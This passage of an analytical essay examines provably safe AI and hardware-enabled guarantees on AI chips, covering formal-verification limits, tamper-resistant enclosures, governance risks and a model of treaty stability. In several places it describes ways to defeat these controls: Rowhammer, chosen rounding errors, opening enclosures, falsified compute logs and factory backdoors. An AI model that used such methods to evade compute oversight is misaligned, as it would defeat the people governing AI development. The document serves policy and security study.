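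Critics replied that nobody can calculate from those equations how something as large as a chip behaves. Omohundro answered that simulation is only one way to prove things about a physical system. His example was a weight on a spring, which obeys *ma* = −*kx*, where *m* is the mass, *a* the acceleration, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance from the resting point. If *v* is the speed, the total energy is

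E = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*².

The energy changes at the rate *v*(*ma* + *kx*), which is zero by the first equation, so the energy stays constant. Since ½*mv*² is never negative, ½*kx*² can never exceed E, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/*k*) from its resting point. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and half a joule of energy, the limit is 10 centimetres, however long the weight swings.

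In this example, an attacker could break the 10-centimetre limit by pushing the weight, which adds energy. A proof can allow for this if the maximum energy the attacker can add is known. If it is 1.5 joules, the limit becomes 20 centimetres. But that maximum cannot be derived from the equations of motion.

In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), an essay he wrote with Ben Goldhaber, Omohundro accepts that a security claim always refers to a specified class of attackers. For the most important infrastructure, he wants that class to include any agent that obeys the laws of physics. No design could guarantee that a chip would survive such an attacker, who might crush it. At most, the design could guarantee that the chip would erase its keys first, which is what he and Tegmark want provable contracts to do.

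### Dickson's objection

Andrew Dickson argues against this position in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His central claim is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that only evidence can settle how well those symbols describe a physical machine.

One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check part of the landing computer's design against every legal input. This ruled out certain design errors, but it could not rule out a defective transistor or show that the rover would land. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk on Mars missions to software. Roughly half of all missions had failed, so flawless software might have reduced the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent.

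Dickson knew of no engineered system with a proof of how it would behave in the physical world, even though a proof that a self-driving car would never crash would be worth a fortune. One reader offered a counterexample, ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that researchers had partly verified by 2015. Another reader pointed out that the proof holds only if the aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. The result is useful, but it supports Dickson's description of what proofs cover.

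He also objected to Tegmark and Omohundro's idea of a DNA synthesiser that operates only with a proof of safety. He argued that predicting precisely what a new virus would do would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher who had declined an offer to co-author "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", is also doubtful. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he compares demanding such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

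Omohundro replied that the synthesiser could require a regulator's signature on each sequence instead of judging the DNA itself. The proof would then cover only the mechanism that checks signatures. This is a good reply, but it gives up the claim that the machine's products are provably safe, and it makes safety depend entirely on a device that someone might open.

Dickson's most important objection for AI chips is that a buyer can't tell from a valid proof about a machine whether it describes the machine in front of them. Somebody would have to confirm that the wires and transistors match the design and that no factory has added a backdoor, which could mean taking the machine apart. Dickson concludes that any guarantee about physical hardware will need intensive and continuous inspection. The following April, Petrie and colleagues similarly gave up hope that early flexHEGs could do without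 inspectors.

### Attacks beneath the model

Omohundro gave bridges as a counterexample. Millions of people cross them every day because engineers have precise rules for building them. Those rules could be written in the proof language Lean, and anyone could then check a design against them without trusting the designer.

A critic answered that these rules work because the designer wants the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and exploit whatever they leave out. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and took this as a reason to build much more complete models.

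Proofs about chips would have to be much more complete to hold under physical attack. Engineers describe a chip in layers, with digital logic at the top, the physical layout of the circuits below it, and the behaviour of electric fields and materials below that. Manufacturers already use formal methods on the top layer. One team proved a division circuit correct in seven and a half hours of computing. But as Omohundro acknowledged in the discussion of the essay he wrote with Goldhaber, this work has mostly concerned digital circuits, which are only one possible target.

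The Rowhammer attack works in a lower layer, where a program that repeatedly accesses some memory cells can change the contents of neighbouring cells, although nothing in the digital description allows it to. Omohundro would model the memory's physics, prove which access patterns are dangerous, and rewrite software to avoid them. This could work for Rowhammer because researchers have already discovered the effect, but it gives less protection against an effect that nobody has noticed. If Anyone Builds It's *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, part of an online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, objects more generally that a proof may fail to govern an AI's behaviour because people are wrong about how the world works.

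Engineers also treat many small errors as random, but an attacker may be able to choose them. An accelerator rounds its results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Omohundro proposes proving a range that must contain the true result. Simple methods can give a range that is far too wide. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, a method that treats the two terms of *x* − *x* separately gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. He expects better provers to tighten such ranges. One reader thought that the ranges would become useless for a large language model, and that developers would have to assume nobody was choosing the rounding errors. The reader added that an attacker who controlled the order of the additions might be able to steer the model dangerously.

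In these exchanges, Omohundro conceded that some physical assumptions would have to enter the proofs as axioms. He said he would like a precise probability that each axiom is true, but doubted that the philosophical groundwork for one exists. After a drifting ship destroyed a bridge in Baltimore, he wrote that "in general, we can't prevent physical failures", only limit their probability and the damage. This grants Dickson's central claim, because the limit is only as good as the evidence for the axioms. The proofs can still be useful, because they can reduce a question about billions of transistors to a few physical assumptions that engineers can test.

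### A bet on an unpickable lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro listed 14 projects that might advance their approach, including tamper-evident sensors, a demonstration network such as a provably secure camera system, and a provably unpickable mechanical lock. Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that it would fail or that nobody would try. Omohundro declined, but Goldhaber staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

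Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has formally verified a lock design that rules out picking and manufactured at least three locks to that design. The design must allow at least 1,000 different keys. If the locks exist, experts may study the design beforehand and have until the end of 2027 to pick one, perhaps in an open contest at a hackers' conference. Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, each man gives half his stake to charity.

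At those stakes, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning is about 9 per cent. He later estimated his chance at below 10 per cent, because he had expected at least one relevant project to begin within six months and none had. He did not concede, and the first deadline has not yet passed.

Even a lock needs a careful specification. One reader asked whether an electronic device shaped like a key, with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors, would count as a pick. An attacker could also try every key. At ten seconds each, 1,000 keys take less than three hours, so the specification must either rule out this attack or require many more possible keys.

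If Goldhaber loses because nobody built the lock, that will be better evidence of how many people wanted to work on it than of whether it was possible. A win would be more informative, but still limited, since a lock is far simpler than an accelerator. In the bet's final stage, attackers try to pick the lock, because both men accepted that a proof alone would not settle whether a real lock can be picked.

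### What the seL4 proof assumes

The operating-system kernel seL4 is one of the best examples of what proof has achieved in practice. Its developers proved that the kernel's C code behaves as its specification requires. They later proved that a correctly configured kernel keeps programs from altering or reading one another's data without permission. For some processors, they extended the work to the machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

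All these results assume that the hardware works as described. The original proof also assumed that the kernel's startup code and some of the code that manages the processor's memory caches were correct. The proof of confidentiality does not cover information that leaks through timing.

The kernel controls which program may use which part of memory, but some devices can read and write memory directly, without going through the processor. The proof assumes that these devices are switched off, trusted or confined by separate hardware. This assumption matters especially for AI hardware because accelerators and network cards depend on direct access. Petrie and Aarne would also use direct access to let a guarantee processor inspect an accelerator's memory. Running the drivers on seL4, as Dalrymple suggested, would therefore leave much of the data centre's hardware to be checked by other means.

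A proof's definitions can also be wrong. A reader of Goldhaber and Omohundro's essay who had worked on provable security in cryptography said that after researchers prove a scheme secure, someone often finds a mistake in the proof or in its definition of security. Cryptographers have had decades to refine their definitions, and a definition of physical tampering has to cover many more kinds of attack.

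### Two kinds of enclosure

A flexHEG relies on its secure enclosure to keep the hardware consistent with its description. The enclosure may be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive, which serve very different purposes.

| | Tamper-evident enclosure | Tamper-responsive enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| What it must achieve | Leave signs of interference that an inspector will find | Disable the chip before an attacker can bypass the rules |
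| Opponent it can deter | One who fears being caught | One who does not mind being caught |
| Equipment | Seals, locks, cameras and regular inspections | Sensors, backup power and a way to disable the chip |
| Likely failures | Someone forges a seal, or inspectors look at too few chips | The sensors miss an attack, or a false alarm destroys an honest owner's chip |

Tamper evidence is much easier to achieve. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring, and many data centres already have the cameras. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but an owner would find it difficult to do this unnoticed on a large share of a data centre's accelerators.

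Random inspection makes use of this difficulty. Suppose inspectors examine 300 of the 10,000 accelerators in the earlier training run. If the owner has tampered with 100 of them, the sample has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Even if the inspectors recognise only half the tampered devices they see, they have about a 78 per cent chance of catching the owner. But if the owner has tampered with a single accelerator, the sample has only a 3 per cent chance of including it.

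Dickson invited readers to name a guarantee against a serious AI threat that was well short of 100 per cent and still worth having. A 78 per cent chance of exposure seems to qualify, because it could deter a government that wants its rivals to keep their side of an agreement. It would not deter a government that had already decided to leave the agreement.

For that case, the enclosure must respond quickly and by itself. A key derived from the casing needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne warn that generating it might take seconds. Active sensors can respond in milliseconds. Losing the key stops the chip only if the chip needs something the key unlocks, such as its firmware. One employee at the manufacturer could undo that protection for every chip by leaking an unlocked copy.

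Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer that tampering cause permanent damage. Engineers could add charged capacitors to existing designs to send a destructive voltage through the chip, but microscopic fuses would have to be part of the chip from the start.

The hardware would need several kinds of sensor to detect cutting, light, radiation and unusual temperatures or voltages. If three sensors each miss 10 per cent of attacks independently, only 0.1 per cent of attacks get past all three. But an attacker who has studied the design will look for a method that all three miss, so the actual rate may be much higher.

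### Certified products and the problem of heat

Secure enclosures are already on sale for the small processors that banks and others use to protect cryptographic keys. The American standard FIPS 140 rates such products, with level 4 the highest. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 products, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although someone had broken an older IBM product.

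This record is encouraging but hard to interpret. The manufacturers publish little about their defences, so outside researchers have had less to study, and a government that broke one would probably not disclose it. The manufacturers' secrecy also conflicts with the open design that flexHEGs require.

An enclosure for an AI accelerator must also let out the chip's heat, which is up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. One option is to put the protective layer between the chip and its cooler, where it must be extremely thin and conduct heat well. The temperature difference across a layer is

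power × thickness ÷ (conductivity × area).

Suppose a chip gives off 1,200 watts of heat through a surface of 16 square centimetres, covered by a layer a tenth of a millimetre thick. If the layer is ordinary plastic, with a conductivity of about 0.3 watts per metre per degree, the temperature difference across it is 250 degrees Celsius, which no chip would survive. If it is copper, the difference is about 0.2 degrees. Designers therefore can't simply wrap the chip in a sensing mesh embedded in plastic.

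The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure and let the heat out through the wall. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, with radio sensors to detect any change in its shape. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside could pass its heat to a second loop outside. Both designs are plausible, but they give an attacker more surface to attack, and neither has the track record of the small certified products.

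Petrie and Aarne say public evidence suggests that the best enclosures are very hard to defeat, but they think a nation-state could probably do it, at a cost per device that is difficult to estimate. Ordinary commercial hardware is weaker. Physical attacks published since 2025 have broken commercial confidential computing, which protects data and attested software inside standard processors.

These judgements seriously weaken Tegmark and Omohundro's comparison of a chip's rule to a law of nature. They matter less for the 2025 flexHEG proposal, which can tolerate some broken devices if breaking many of them is slow, expensive or likely to be noticed.

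### What a proof can add to breakable hardware

The unknown cost per device may matter more than whether anyone can open an enclosure. Suppose a government spends 100 million dollars learning to open them, then 100,000 dollars on each further device. Freeing all 10,000 accelerators would cost about 1.1 billion dollars. If each enclosure instead held a rack of 72 accelerators and cost the same to open, the government would need to open only 139, and the total would fall to about 114 million dollars.

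A software flaw in the guarantee processor could spare an attacker all this expense. The attacker might exploit it over the network on every device at once, at almost no extra cost per device. Verified software can prevent many of these attacks, as the HACMS tests suggested. The attacker then has to open enclosures one at a time, which takes longer and gives inspectors more chances to notice.

Proofs can also limit the damage from devices that an attacker opens. A compromised interlock could omit every other device from the FLOP log it passes on, so that a model from a huge training run would appear to have taken almost no computation. One compromised device might be enough to do this, and random inspection would probably miss it.

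Engineers could look for such weaknesses by trying to prove a stronger statement, for example that the reported total stays nearly correct even if an attacker controls any ten devices. The proof would fail for the log alone. It might succeed if the verifier also required a separate receipt from every accelerator in the data centre and compared them, because the uncompromised devices would report the work that the compromised one had left out. Petrie and Aarne describe a similar weakness in their encryption scheme, where someone who breaks into one device could forge messages from the devices that send data to it. They suggest that each sender periodically sign a summary of its messages with a private key that the receiver does not have.

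No such proof can establish how many devices an attacker can afford to open. Finding out takes experiments, and Petrie and Aarne want outside experts to attack any proposed enclosure before anyone relies on it. They add that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better placed to judge whether an enclosure could withstand an attack by another state. But a government that knows how to open the best enclosures has good reason to keep this from rivals who are being asked to trust those enclosures.

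## Who would set the rules, and could the hardware arrive in time?

If chips enforce whatever rules the authorised parties have signed, those parties control a large part of the world's computing, and an enclosure that nobody can open protects their bad rules as well as their good ones. Supporters of certified hardware therefore have to explain who would hold that power and what would stop them from abusing it. They also have to get the hardware into data centres before the AI systems they worry about arrive.

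### Omohundro's answer on totalitarian control

In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute released *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI*, a podcast interview about provable contracts. The host described a totalitarian state that uses hardware to control what its people may do, and asked how to avoid that outcome. Omohundro called the question critical and said he had only "initial thoughts".

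He proposed a hierarchy of meta-contracts, with something like the US Constitution or its Bill of Rights at the top. Every new contract would have to be provably consistent with those above it.

Rights are as hard to formalise as harms. Suppose the top contract guarantees every chip owner at least 10²⁰ operations a day. If a ministry tries to cut its critics' allowance to zero, its rule can't be proved consistent with the top contract, so the chips reject it. But unless the top contract also covers communication, the ministry could still bar its critics from sending their results to anyone.

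The hierarchy can hold officials to a constitution but offers no protection if a tyrant writes that constitution. Omohundro accepted this, saying that different societies would choose different values, that humanity had long struggled to find the best political system, and that it would be bad if totalitarian forces took charge.

Keeping people out of the loop, as he wants, adds to the risk. It protects the system against an AGI that might manipulate them, but it also removes officials who might refuse to carry out an unjust order.

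### Power over owners and over states

Some of the most detailed objections come from the designers of flexHEGs. Aarne and Petrie (2025) acknowledge in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third of the April 2025 reports, that a global system for controlling computation could be abused in many ways. Allowing chips to work only near approved servers is less open to abuse than licensing each chip separately, because whoever runs the servers can choose where chips work but can't single out one owner.

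The essay *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* calls flexHEGs particularly promising but lists basic political questions as open: who may see the data on a chip's location, who issues licences, and who enforces the rules.

States also worry that a binding ruleset might fail for only one side. Suppose two rival blocs must both sign any change to the rules. One bloc secretly finds a software flaw that frees all its own chips at once, then refuses to sign any change. The other bloc's chips stay bound while the first bloc's run without limits. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility could make a binding ruleset unacceptable to many important states. It is a more serious problem than wounded national pride, because a government that fully supported the rules could still reject the ruleset for the sake of its own security.

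A shared veto would also let any one state cause the shutdown that required a blocking minority in the original flexHEG. Aarne and Petrie consider ways to extend the old rules during a dispute, but they also suggest that states might welcome the veto because AI development could affect all of humanity. States that have fallen behind could use the veto to make the leaders slow down or share their technology, so the leaders have a good reason not to grant it.

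Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer a narrower promise that their AI will not threaten other countries' security, for instance by undermining those countries' nuclear deterrents. Such a promise is hard to check because the threatening technology may not exist yet. By the time it does, the states that accepted the promise may be too weak to demand anything better.

### Open designs, several signatures, or no enforcement

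Petrie and colleagues insist that flexHEG designs be open source and open to audit, to address fears of hidden control. This helps, but a published design can still contain a weakness that nobody notices. Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. So they suggest that rival states review every design choice together, or jointly design the most sensitive parts from the start. The secure enclosure probably needs this joint work most, because formal verification works less well for physical defences than for software.

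If the rival blocs can't work together, each could supply a guarantee processor for the same device, which would lock whenever the two processors' outputs differed. A backdoor in one would then be useless without a matching backdoor in the other. The blocs would still have to trust whatever compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with two nested enclosures, one made by each bloc. In their example, this redundancy raises the added cost from 5 to 10 per cent. Judging by Petrie and Aarne's guesses about what developers would tolerate, a 10 per cent added cost would need strong political support.

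The factories also need monitoring, so Aarne and Petrie propose resident observers from each bloc, independent testing of every guarantee processor, and random allocation of finished devices to customers. Inspectors would closely examine about one device in a thousand. If a saboteur slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of examining at least one. The chance falls to 0.1 per cent for a single altered device. This is a serious gap because one compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model, although random allocation makes it hard for the saboteur to obtain that device.

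Petrie and colleagues would require several major states to approve each rule, to keep any one government from dominating. Licences can instead be set up so that any one of seven governments can keep a chip running, and all seven must refuse before it stops. This protects an owner whom six governments dislike, but it also lets a friendly seventh keep a dangerous project going. Several governments can also agree on an abusive rule, particularly one that hurts only people outside their own circle.

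Their remaining reply is to leave out enforcement and have chips only verify claims. Such chips give a state no new power to stop anybody's work, and owners always know what they are disclosing. Aarne and Petrie say owners could refuse an illegal demand. The chip would allow this, but owners would need courts to protect them afterwards. Aarne and Petrie also concede that the hardware would make some reporting requirements easier to impose.

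Verification has a weakness that enforcement lacks. A government could claim that 10,000 chips had gone missing and move them to a secret data centre. The chips would still be unable to do prohibited work if the hardware enforced the rules, but with verification alone they could run anything, and other states would have to decide whether to believe the claim. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a government could restore confidence by verifiably denying operating licences to lost chips, which brings back a limited form of enforcement.

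They add some protections that work with any of these arrangements. Governments could write limits on the system into national law, or even their constitutions. Enforcement would apply only to specialised AI chips and never to personal communication devices. Owners could also be allowed to decline updates, so they would accept only rules that gave them more options. That would stop a future government from tightening the rules, but it would also mean that nobody could force an owner to install a security fix.

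All these replies assume that AI could become as dangerous as nuclear technology, a premise Petrie and colleagues state openly. They argue that governments which believed this would impose oversight anyway, and that flexHEGs could make it more private and more international. This is persuasive if the alternative is inspectors with access to everything, but less so as a reason to install the enforcement mechanism early, since a government could find other uses for it before anyone had established that the danger was real.

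### Would rivals keep an agreement?

Even an agreement that every government considers fair might collapse if one of them could gain by breaking it. Aarne and Petrie model this as a simple game between two rival states or blocs. Each gets a value of 1 while both keep the agreement. If one breaks it, the other soon follows, and they race until one side wins or a catastrophe ruins both.

Let *W* be the value of winning the race, *c* the chance of catastrophe during it, and *p* the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing counts as 0, and so does a catastrophe. The expected value of breaking the agreement is then *W*(1 − *c*)*p*, and neither side gains by breaking it if

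*W*(1 − *c*)*p* < 1.

In the reports' main example, *W* is 1.5 and *c* is 10 per cent, so the agreement holds if *p* is below 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 per cent. Elsewhere they give this figure as 75 per cent, at which breaking the agreement would be worth very slightly more than keeping it.

The reports are inconsistent about *W*. Petrie and colleagues' overview says the agreement is stable if states do not see winning as massively better than the existing balance of power, and adds "≥1.5 times better" in brackets, which could be either a definition of "massively better" or the condition itself. The main text of the third report also says "≥1.5 times", clearly as the condition, but its appendix assumes that *W* is at most 1.5. The appendix must be right, because a more valuable victory makes breaking the agreement more tempting. If *W* were 3, even a 50 per cent chance of winning would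 give an expected value of 3 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 1.35.

The result depends heavily on this number, as the formula shows for other values.

| Value of winning (*W*) | Chance of catastrophe in a race (*c*) | Breaking the agreement pays if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

Halving the chance of catastrophe barely matters in the first two rows, but raising *W* from 1.5 to 2 removes most of the safety margin. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. If states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, *W* would be between 2 and 10. If they cared mostly about keeping what they have, it would be close to 1. Nobody has measured this. *W* might well be nearer the upper end for a government that expects AI to bring lasting military dominance.

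Aarne and Petrie start their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They argue that the figure should be higher for an uncoordinated race, which could also lead to a war between great powers. That is reasonable, but the model depends on the governments believing it, and they might trust their own country's developers to be more careful.

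Treating defeat as equal to catastrophe also makes the agreement look more stable than it is. Aarne and Petrie admit that a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If a state values losing at 0.5 instead of 0, the expected value of breaking the agreement becomes (1 − *c*)[*pW* + 0.5(1 − *p*)], and in the main example the threshold for *p* falls from 74 to 61 per cent.

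One of the printed formulas is also wrong. Aarne and Petrie say that keeping the agreement is better, however likely victory is, if *c* is greater than 1 ÷ *W*, but the correct threshold from the inequality is 1 − 1 ÷ *W*. The two thresholds are equal when *W* is 2, but when *W* is 4 the printed one is a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe and the correct one is 75 per cent. The main example does not use this formula, so the error does not affect its 74 per cent figure.

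The model is most useful for comparing types of agreement. When chips only verify compliance, a detected violation frees both sides at once, so the first to break the agreement gains little and *p* stays near 50 per cent. When chips enforce the rules, a side that has secretly learned to bypass them may keep its lead for months while its rival works out how to free its own chips. Aarne and Petrie conclude that verification is probably more stable, as long as checks are frequent and nobody can gain a decisive advantage within hours. If someone could, chips that block the first violation would be better. The collapse of a verification agreement would also release a large amount of unrestricted computing power immediately, which could make the resulting race very dangerous.

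Getting a leading state to sign an agreement is harder than keeping two equals in one. Aarne and Petrie say that a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still join, given plausible values. With *W* at 1.5, the risk of catastrophe would have to be about 17 per cent, well above the 10 per cent in their main example. If the risk were lower, the weaker side would have to offer concessions.

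The model treats *p* as given, but in practice each government would have to guess it. Two governments could each believe they had an 80 per cent chance of winning, and then both would want to race.

### The target dates

In August 2024, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* predicted compelling prototypes by the end of 2025 if someone organised a consolidated research effort. The memo offered no funding, but it expected funders to come forward soon. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne set the more ambitious goal of having the technology ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. They chose that year because companies planned to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030, and developers might still be using those data centres and their chips when much more powerful AI arrived.

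Petrie and Aarne's own estimates make 2027 look very optimistic for hardware built into the accelerator. They estimate that adding the mechanism to all leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years, and they cite reports that Nvidia takes about three years to bring a major change from design to release. Older chips then have to become obsolete, which they estimate, using Epoch AI figures, takes another 2.7 to 3.9 years from the launch of a new generation. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer begins serious work.

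If manufacturers had started in April 2025, the first suitable chips would have appeared between April 2026 and April 2029, and chips without the mechanism would have dropped out of frontier development between the end of 2028 and early 2033. If they start in October 2026, the older chips would drop out between mid-2030 and autumn 2034, by the same estimate. These dates assume that all new accelerators include the mechanism and that the world's computing power keeps growing at its recent pace. If growth slowed, older chips would stay useful for longer.

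The old chips also cause a political problem. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of them, based on manufacturers' sales records, followed by registration, inspections and perhaps a recall to fit some chips with flexHEG components. They think a census could easily cover most of the stock, because a few companies own most of the chips, but they doubt that anyone could prove a government had no secret data centre. A state that signed an agreement in 2030 would therefore have to trust what its rivals said about some of the hardware sold before then.

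Retrofitted components and new firmware could arrive sooner but would give weaker protection. Firmware changes would still usually need the chip designer's help.

The manufacturers have little commercial reason to hurry. A purpose-built guarantee processor would take engineering time, and Aarne and Petrie observe that companies in the industry already compromise on security testing in the rush to beat competitors. Buyers can seldom judge how secure a chip is, so they rarely reward a company that takes more care. An open design could also expose a company's trade secrets.

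Bodies such as ARIA, which paid for the three 2025 reports, have provided funding. But the published prototypes, such as the one-board system for estimating training computation, fall well short of the memo's goals for the end of 2025. A flexHEG also needs an enclosure that can withstand attack by a state, which can only be tested on physical hardware.

### Selling verification as a way to spread AI

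In their 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Ammann and Dalrymple presented the technology as a way to let more people and countries use powerful AI safely. The flexHEG memo had presented it mainly as a way to enforce international rules. The essay is part of a collection of projects meant to prepare the world for advanced AI.

Ammann and Dalrymple argue that governments must currently choose between letting AI spread, which risks theft and misuse, and restricting it, which holds back its benefits. Verification could ease that choice by benefiting both buyers and sellers. A data-centre company could prove to customers that nobody had sabotaged their workloads. An American developer could sell foreign buyers a model that ran only on chips with the mechanism, so they could use the model but not copy it or remove its safeguards.

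This gives the technology a market that doesn't depend on a treaty. Petrie and colleagues had already sketched a similar path. Export controls and demand for better protection of models would pay for early versions, governments would then require the chips in some data centres, and an international body would take over if a crisis made states want an agreement. Early use would reveal faults before a treaty depended on the chips.

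A commercial start makes the hardware more likely to be built, but it does not settle the dispute over sovereignty. A country that imports the chips must accept limits chosen by the exporting country or company, perhaps without any vote on later changes. Petrie and colleagues' path also begins with designs that other governments had no part in making and would have to review afterwards for backdoors. Rivals may therefore find the hardware harder to trust.

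Ammann and Dalrymple do not expect companies to build the technology unaided. They say that no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives, and the market undersupplies security in general. They propose a three-year public programme costing about $30 million, run either like DARPA, the American defence research agency, or as a small non-profit with a single technical goal. The programme would work in the open and aim for technology readiness level 5 or 6, meaning a prototype that works in conditions close to those of real use. Industry would then finish the design.

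The goal is lower than the memo's level 7, and the deadline is at least two years later. Ammann and Dalrymple also warn that data centres built over the next few years will contain most future AI hardware, which is a problem for a programme that takes three years to produce a prototype. If the programme had begun at the end of 2025, it would finish at the end of 2028. If manufacturers started only then, older chips would be displaced between late 2032 and late 2036, based on Petrie and Aarne's estimate. Ammann and Dalrymple want chip designers involved from the beginning, which could save some of that time.

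### Methods that need no new chip

Petrie and colleagues recognise that other methods could be ready sooner, including inspections of data centres, rewards for whistleblowers, satellite and other remote surveillance, and financial intelligence. Intelligence agencies could look for unexplained buildings with large power supplies, or for sudden changes in the habits of a rival's AI researchers. These methods can also provide context that a chip lacks, such as whether a cluster belongs to a hospital or an army.

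Petrie and colleagues say flexHEGs might be entirely unnecessary if the main rivals trusted one another enough to accept less secure and less private checks. Cankaya and colleagues' plan to monitor the edge of the data centre would not need them either. But inspectors who can see enough to confirm that a training run is legal may also learn how to copy it. FlexHEGs were meant to solve this problem, which is worst between the states that trust one another least.

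Petrie and colleagues expect some readers to find their proposal excessive and others to think it will come too late, and they concede that either group may be right. They still favour starting the research, partly because better hardware security would help protect AI models from theft in any case. They suggest that even a few prototype devices could let rival states practise testing each other's models before anyone had replaced the rest of the world's chips.
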